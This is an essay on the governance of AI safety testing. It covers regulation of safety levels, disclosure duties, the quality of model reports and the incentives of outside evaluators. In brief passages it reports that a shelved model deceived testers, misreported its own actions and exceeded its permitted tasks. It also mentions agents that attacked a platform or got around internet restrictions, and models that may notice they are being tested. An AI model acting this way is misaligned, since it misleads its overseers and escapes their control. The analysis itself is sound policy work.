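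Suppose Pellworth is the specialist and builds its assistant on a larger developer's model. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by the developer)²

Pellworth's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by Pellworth)².

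Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product's final safety is 0.5. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level for Pellworth's finished product but requires nothing of the developer.

| Minimum for Pellworth's product | Developer adds | Pellworth adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Pellworth's profit |
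|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing. At 0.38, the developer stops spending on safety because Pellworth must reach the minimum regardless. Pellworth does only what the rule requires, so the product ends up less safe than without the rule. A minimum of 0.60 raises safety because it is higher than what the companies would have achieved without the rule. The developer then adds just enough to keep Pellworth in business.

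Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their simplest model, for any split of revenue that leaves both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level of safety makes the product less safe. Rules for both companies can make it safer. If the developer must reach 0.5 and Pellworth's finished product must reach 1, the final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked such a deal without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

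The result assumes that safety is a single number, that costs rise steeply, and that the developer knows exactly how its customer will respond. The proof also leaves out performance, although Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in simulations that included it. In one simulation, a developer supplied three specialists, and a minimum safety level that applied only to the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses. A real developer also has a reputation to protect and sells to customers whom no rule covers, so it has other reasons to keep investing in safety. No empirical study has examined whether AI developers have cut back in this way.

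Required tests could make the problem worse. In the economic model, Pellworth must actually reach the minimum, but a real regulator sees a test score. If Pellworth can raise its score by training on the questions, the developer may cut its safety work and Pellworth may not replace it. This is an inference from the economic model, not one of its results, but it is a reason to be careful with rules that apply only to the companies that adapt or use an AI model.

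### A release stopped by the company's own tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for instructions.

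Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, but OpenAI did not think this made up for the failures.

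The reports describe these as OpenAI's own tests and mention no outside body that required them. A bad result stopped a release, as one would expect from what the practitioners said. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because the tests measured whether an agent stays within its instructions and reports honestly on what it did, which matters to a company that hands its accounts to one. A failure on a test that OpenAI considered irrelevant to its users might not have stopped the release.

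Outside pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee had planned a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Regardless of OpenAI's view of the tests, releasing a model that had failed them for similar behaviour would have been risky.

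Everything known about the results comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the scores. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

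## What companies disclose about required tests

Outsiders usually read a document about a safety test rather than watch the test itself. The developer writes most of these documents, and different readers get different ones. Suppose a company called Pellworth tries 200 times to make its assistant reveal one customer's balance to another and succeeds three times.

| Document | Who reads it | What it might contain about the three leaks |
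|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | A sentence saying that Pellworth tests for leaks, perhaps with the rate of 1.5% |
| Report to a regulator | Officials | The rate, the method and Pellworth's reasons for accepting the risk |
| Full audit report | Pellworth's board and managers, sometimes a regulator | The auditor's view of the test and of Pellworth's response |
| Audit summary | Customers or the public | The scope of the audit and its conclusion |
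| Certificate | Customers | Nothing, only the standard, the scope and the dates |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of split for audits, because the full report may contain trade secrets or details an attacker could use. It also warns that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A bank that reads only Pellworth's system card has to trust Pellworth's choice of what to include.

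### What must be public and what may be redacted

The California legislature's stated reason for SB 53 was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", as reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and example cases. The law therefore requires publication. A California Assembly analysis calls this approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

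The table compares SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, by the time of release | A summary of the model report, if assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it | A Risk Report every three to six months, with test results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risk |
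| What others get in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, for a state office | The full model report, for the AI Office | The full Risk Report, for at least 200 employees and sometimes an outside reviewer |
| Grounds for leaving things out of the public version | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and other reasons the policy does not list |

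The Code gives officials the most detail. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may get much less. In California, even the state receives only a summary of the internal-use assessments, normally every three months, according to the text of the law in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

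All three allow a developer to withhold commercial secrets. A bad result is not itself a trade secret, but the details needed to interpret it might be. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers should never redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should rule out the worst omissions. It also requires developers to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

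Anthropic promises to mark every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly. An outside reviewer would also comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic only has to arrange such a review if the trust that helps govern the company requests one, or if two conditions are both met. The model must meet a demanding definition of being able to automate AI research, and the redactions must be so heavy that public readers cannot judge the conclusions. Otherwise, the main check on the public version is that many employees have read the full version and can object.

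When a company publishes a commitment, outsiders can compare it with what the company later releases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so. This is an accusation, not a finding by the state, but outsiders could not have made it if OpenAI's commitments had been confidential. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a developer's system card, usage policy and licence all have to agree.

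Apart from California's law, American developers often have little duty to publish what their tests reveal. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and investors face no risk. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that hid known dangers while claiming its system was safe.

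### A checklist for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the danger that the test concerns, and which results would point towards or away from it
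- the number and type of questions, and how people or software marked the answers
- the model version, the safeguards in place and the elicitation
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- the scores of human experts or another point of comparison
- the conclusions, and what evidence would have changed them

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or none. On one criterion, for example, a report gets half a point if it makes clear whether a score would be strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent. For the full point, it must also give the score range and say whether the developer chose that range before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level laboratory skill.

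A developer gets credit only for information in the model report itself. An expert score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count, because readers may never look there. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they grade the reporting, not the test. A developer could earn every point by describing a useless test in full detail, but readers could then see that the test was useless.

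### What three leading reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed at the time and came out before the standard. For most tests, two analysts graded independently and settled disagreements in a meeting. They then sent their grades to the companies for comment.

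After merging criteria that are alternatives to each other, the researchers had 23 to check. Together, the reports met 16 of these at least partly and eight fully, but no single report did nearly as well. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.

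Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

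OpenAI's report shows how much the test format can matter. On a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to find all the correct answers to each question. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but did not say that the easier one might hide a difference between the models. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

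Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them, so a reader could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or a plan.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is especially important for a required test, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

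Three reports are too few to represent the industry, and all three analysts had helped write the standard. They say reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed. In ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, several government institutes now ask for much of the same information, including the test's purpose and method, the exact system tested and the uncertainty.

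Larger studies cover more models but in less detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models for completeness, at a total cost of less than three dollars. Reports lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Yet xAI got poor grades for both risk assessment and information sharing in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The two studies used different criteria and covered different dates, but the contrast is a reason not to treat complete documentation as proof of good testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for collecting published results in a common format, comes with a similar warning that its completeness scores do not measure how thorough the evaluation was.

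### When the tests no longer discriminate

Some developers now admit that their tests have become too easy. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in the hacking benchmark Cybench when given 30 attempts at each. The analysis quotes Anthropic's conclusion in the model's system card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression."

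A developer that cannot rely on its benchmarks needs another argument, such as a comparison with a model it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, bases much of its case on such a comparison. Anthropic had already assessed a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable than Fable 5 overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, also relies on the model not being more capable than Anthropic's best.

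The argument is reasonable if the assessment of the stronger model was sound and the comparison is precise. It would be weaker if a developer compared each model only with the one before. If the comparison missed differences smaller than two points, five successive models could each be almost two points better than the last, and the fifth could be almost ten points better than the only model that anyone examined closely. Anthropic limits this problem by using its most capable model for the comparison.

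Equal capability may not mean equal risk either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts Anthropic's comparison provided somebody has checked whether a lower price and higher speed make a difference. They could, because they allow more attempts. In the earlier hacking example, five attempts at a task gave a 41% chance of at least one success. If the price halves, the same money buys ten attempts, and the chance rises to 65%. Mowshowitz also complains that the tests of the model's autonomy are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". Readers can check a benchmark score more easily than a judgement like this, but an honest judgement is still better than a score the developer knows to be uninformative.

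In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was its first to reach the Critical level of hacking ability under the company's own framework. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Many companies would rather not announce such an alarming test result, but it also advertises a powerful product, so disclosing it is weaker evidence of candour than admitting that a safeguard had failed.

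System cards also change after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) corrected its results on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. It also added results from updated alignment tests. About four days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models above a certain capability, to match an earlier card. Public logs of such changes are good practice because, without them, a customer who relied on the first version would not know that a figure or a promise had changed.

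### Late and missing reports

In spring 2025, even leading developers sometimes released a model without the accompanying report. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Stanford (2025) reports that British lawmakers asked Google about its public commitments because its Gemini 2.5 report was so late, and that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish a shorter model card. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) said the cyberattack section of a Llama card had minimal detail and no quantitative results.

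The leading American companies now tend to publish safety documents when they release a model. OpenAI released its safety overview together with Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, the day of the model's release, though these are only two examples. SB 53 legally requires this timing from large developers of frontier models. The companies have not become more open in every way. They engaged less with the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* than with the 2024 edition, and researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

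Published results are much rarer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 models had a published safety result of their own, and nine of those results were available by launch. The count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, and SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American companies. The count also does not show that Chinese companies skip testing, because the results of the national content test go to the authorities rather than the public.

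### When silence is bad news

Economists have argued that companies can be expected to disclose good results even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, show why buyers should suspect a seller that keeps quiet.

In a simple example, five developers' models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a safety test, and customers know that all five ran it. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 70, from each. The developers with 90 and 80 therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three scores average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The last two average 55, so the developer with 60 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the developer that hasn't published has the lowest score.

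This only works if publishing is cheap, nobody can lie about the score, and readers understand it. They also have to know that the developer ran the test, which is often not the case in AI. Suppose only half of 100 developers run a test that always finds a fault, and ten of the 100 models have one, divided evenly between the two halves. The 45 developers with a clean result publish it. Five others found a fault and stay silent, along with the 50 that did not test, five of which have a faulty model. The chance that a silent developer's model is faulty is therefore

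(5 + 5) / 55 ≈ 18%.

This is higher than the original 10% but far from proof of a problem. If customers knew that every developer had run the test, they could conclude that all the silent ones had faulty models. Customers could therefore learn a lot from a public register of which tests each developer ran, even if it contained no results.

Companies sometimes hide bad results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Merck did this despite the drug industry's strict testing rules, so requiring tests does not by itself ensure that the public learns the results.

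### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a law requiring developers to publish any test results they have can backfire if it does not also require them to test. If companies obey the law, customers can assume that a silent company has no results, not that it is hiding bad ones. A company can then avoid publishing bad results by not testing.

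Suppose a clean result is worth 2 to Pellworth, in millions of dollars, because it attracts customers. A fault that Pellworth has to disclose costs it 20. One model in ten has a fault, and a test that always finds it costs 0.1. If Pellworth must disclose the result, testing is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 = −0.3,

so it does not test. If it could hide a fault at no cost, testing would be worth

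0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7,

so it would test and publish only good news. The public would not learn about the faults, but Pellworth's engineers would, and they might repair them.

The outcome also depends on when Pellworth has to report. If the law covers only the model that goes on sale, Pellworth can test early and repair what it finds. With a repair that costs 5 and always works, testing is worth

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (2 − 5) − 0.1 = 1.4.

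A law that leaves time for repairs therefore discourages testing much less, as long as Pellworth can repair the faults. But the public would not learn about the repaired faults, which matters if the repair only trains the model to pass the test.

A duty both to test and to disclose closes the gap. Pellworth would still lose 0.3 on average by testing, but it would test if it expected to lose more by ignoring the law. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 3.

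The joint duty still leaves Pellworth to decide how hard to look. Suppose it can choose a test that finds only some of the faults, at the same cost, and customers cannot tell the difference. If s is the share of faults that the test finds, testing is worth

(1 − 0.1 × s) × 2 − 0.1 × s × 20 − 0.1 = 1.9 − 2.2 × s.

| Share of faults the test finds | Chance of a clean report | Value to Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
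| 100% | 90% | −0.3 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 99% | 1.68 |

Pellworth does best with the test that misses nine out of ten faults. With that test, it still obeys the law and publishes an accurate result.

Better reporting reduces this temptation. If the report describes the test well enough for customers to value a clean result in proportion to s, the weakest test in the table is worth −0.10 to Pellworth. Its advantage over the thorough test shrinks from 1.98 to about 0.2, but does not disappear, because a thorough test still risks finding a fault that costs 20. The law would also need to require a minimum level of effort, or have someone other than Pellworth run the test.

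The figures are invented, and no known study has measured whether disclosure rules make AI developers test less. But SB 53 has the problem the example illustrates, because a developer can avoid an awkward disclosure by promising less in its own framework. The example also leaves out other reasons to test, such as fear of lawsuits or a desire to find faults before customers do.

### How much secrecy is justified

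A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. Details of how testers bring out a model's full ability can be sensitive too, because the same prompts would work for an attacker. These details may also be valuable to a competitor. Once a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training.

These reasons justify withholding some details, but not most of what the three 2025 reports left out. The number of questions, the scores of human experts and the uncertainty of a result are of little use to someone making a weapon. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill many of the gaps by copying a few facts from the benchmark's original paper.

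Even an example question need not give much away. McCaslin and colleagues show one that asks for a way to modify a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the property to change and the steps of the answer, but leave enough for a reader to see that the task demands a detailed laboratory protocol. Leaked questions are also a smaller problem when there is only one. If Anthropic had published one of its 33 questions on biological weapons and every later model had memorised the answer, their scores would have risen by at most

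1 / 33 ≈ 3 percentage points,

and Anthropic could have avoided even that by dropping the question from later tests.

Developers have a better case for not committing to exact thresholds. The science is young, and several weak results together may be more worrying than one strong result. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic has published thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers register in advance what evidence would significantly raise their estimate of the risk, while remaining free to change their minds. This would reveal no dangerous information, and a developer that changed its mind would have to explain why.

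McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show details that really are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The body would state in the model report what it checked, for example that the elicitation followed good practice, and the developer would lose no points for leaving the details out. The public would then have to trust that body instead of the company selling the model. The statement is useful only if the body saw enough to judge the test and could have refused to endorse it.

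## Who pays the outside evaluator, and what the evaluator may see

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims only as far as its contract with the developer allows. The developer usually picks the evaluator, and the two privately negotiate access, the timetable and the right to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, says these contracts are almost always confidential. Many contributors to the paper work for evaluators or AI insurers and would benefit from more auditing, but they also know first-hand how it works.

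### From contract to report

Suppose a bank will buy Pellworth's chat assistant only after an outside evaluation, and Pellworth just wants the evaluator to sign off. Pellworth can weaken the evaluation at every step without asking anyone to lie.

| Step | What Pellworth can arrange | What the bank could demand instead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The evaluator with the easiest test | An evaluator that the bank picks |
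| Payment | A fee from Pellworth, with a hint of more work next year | A fixed fee from a fund that Pellworth does not control |
| Scope | Only the best-behaved version of the assistant | Every version that the bank will use |
| Access | The same chat window that customers get | Versions without safeguards, test records and interviews with staff |
| Time | Three days just before the launch | Several weeks, and a new test after major changes |
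| Publication | A right to edit or block the report | The evaluator's own text, with Pellworth's objections attached |

The right to block publication makes the choice of evaluator much more powerful. Say the assistant has a serious flaw, and any one evaluator has a 40% chance of finding it. A single evaluator will miss the flaw 60% of the time. If Pellworth hires three evaluators whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one misses it is

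1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%,

and Pellworth can show the bank that report and bury the others.

Evaluators get their funding from philanthropy and from AI developers. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, rules out fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

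In other kinds of auditing, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees often counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one below 15% of its fees. That many would be hard to find, because the EU's drafters expected its rules for the most capable models to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Those who test a model before release seldom have more than a few weeks, and often have only days. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists other obstacles, such as tight limits on how many questions evaluators can ask and developers that update the model during a test. Short tests can easily mislead. The team that got past Anthropic's safeguards on biological weapons needed roughly 40 hours, so an evaluation that stopped after 20 hours could have truthfully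 reported that the safeguards held.

Developers have good reasons for some of the limits on what evaluators may see. A careless evaluator could leak a model's weights or a customer's data. Evaluators, in turn, worry that the developer will see their secret test questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

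It is also fair to let a company correct factual errors before publication. The paper suggests keeping the company's objections on record for readers to see. Many system cards give readers far less. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators that keep full editorial control.

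No known study has measured how often AI developers exploit these openings, but researchers in another field have changed the contract terms and measured the effects.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator.

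Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

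The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
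- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the colleges remeasured a sample of them too. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

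Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An honest AI audit would probably change less if nobody had the power to act on it.

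Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together, though they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Some misreporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

The state later adopted much of the design. According to 3ie (2019), which funded part of the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the 2015 reform.

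### Why AI evaluations are harder to recheck

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the result with a fixed limit. A second evaluator can likewise repeat an AI test, which would expose an invented score but not a poor choice of test. If Pellworth's evaluator asks 500 easy questions and reports 98%, an honest repeat will also give about 98%.

Suppose instead that the second evaluator uses its own methods and finds a flaw that the first one missed. The first evaluator may have been dishonest, or just less skilled or less lucky, or Pellworth may have changed the model in between. A bonus for agreement, like the one in Gujarat, could do harm here, because two evaluators who barely look will both report no flaws and earn the bonus.

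An evaluator can be tested on a case where somebody already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer build hidden flaws into ten copies of a model and mix them with sound copies. Finding six of the ten would be some evidence of the evaluator's skill, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

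The small number of AI developers is another difficulty. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team that falsified all 15 reports would face at least one recheck with probability

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%.

An evaluator that tests three models a year would have only a 49% chance of having any of its work rechecked that year, so a regulator would need to recheck a larger share.

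Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the plants. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, and evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a random draw between the two would make little sense. If only two organisations can do a certain test, a random draw gives each about half the work, regardless of how well they perform.

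Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. An AI evaluator can do roughly what the colleges did by testing a product through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. Testers who do this may have to break the developer's terms of use, so they need legal protection. The model may also detect that it is being tested, even when the developer is unaware of the test.

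### The dispute over private verifiers

The campaign group Fathom wants licensed private verifiers to check developers against government standards. Under its proposal, developers that volunteer for these checks would get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would keep the technical facts separate from political decisions.

In 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised on California's November report, described a similar scheme in which the private body can also penalize a developer. The policy researcher Keller Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's version lacks this power. A verifier's only real sanction would be to drop the client and lose the income.

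The case for private verifiers is that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, while competing firms have a reason to invent better tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a mostly private system for similar reasons, with public bodies setting standards and supervising the auditors. It adds that a government that also carried out the audits would hold a great deal of power over AI.

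Scholl thinks AI verifiers would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would. Any punishment for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and price.

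Some evidence supports this mechanism. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Supporters of licensing can answer that the credit rating agencies faced no serious threat of losing their licences. A small calculation shows how large the threat has to be. Suppose a reputation for leniency earns a verifier an extra $2 million a year, and the only thing that can expose it is a disaster, which has a 3% chance of happening each year. Leniency pays unless the verifier then loses more than

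2 / 0.03 ≈ $67 million.

If a regulator instead has a 20% chance each year of catching it through rechecks, a loss of more than $10 million is enough. The risk of losing a licence worth $20 million would therefore keep the verifier honest in the second case but not in the first.

The government must also be willing to revoke a verifier's licence. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A state with three licensed AI verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient.

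Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a verifier, but argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The second year in Gujarat suggests that random assignment and competition are compatible, because auditors who could not compete for clients still competed for the accuracy bonus. A regulator could send more work to the verifiers that find the most planted flaws. Nobody has tried this for AI, and it would work only if planted flaws are a fair test. Still, Scholl's objection is much stronger against verifiers that developers choose than against those that a regulator assigns.

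Assigning an evaluator to a developer does not necessarily determine who pays. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Insurers or large customers could pay instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend a particular payment model but calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. It also proposes a waiting period for people moving between a developer and its auditor, and a rule that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit. The rule on shares would be hard to introduce quickly, because many experts on these AI models hold shares in the companies that built them.

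For now, California has chosen a lighter remedy, the register of auditors under AB 1405. Registered auditors must state the limits of their audits, so a bank could see that Pellworth's auditor tested only one version of the assistant. But companies will still hire their own auditors, so a register alone does not remove an auditor's wish to be hired again.

### Four levels of assurance

A report may be called an audit whether it rests on three weeks of questions or years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reports. A level describes the auditor's certainty, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

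| Level | Access and evidence | Duration | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Questions to several versions of a model, some with filters off; a few internal documents and staff interviews | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| 2: moderate | A partial view of the model's internal workings; training and test logs; interviews across departments; repeats of some of the company's own tests | Months | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
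| 3: high | Full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, and several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways of cheating |

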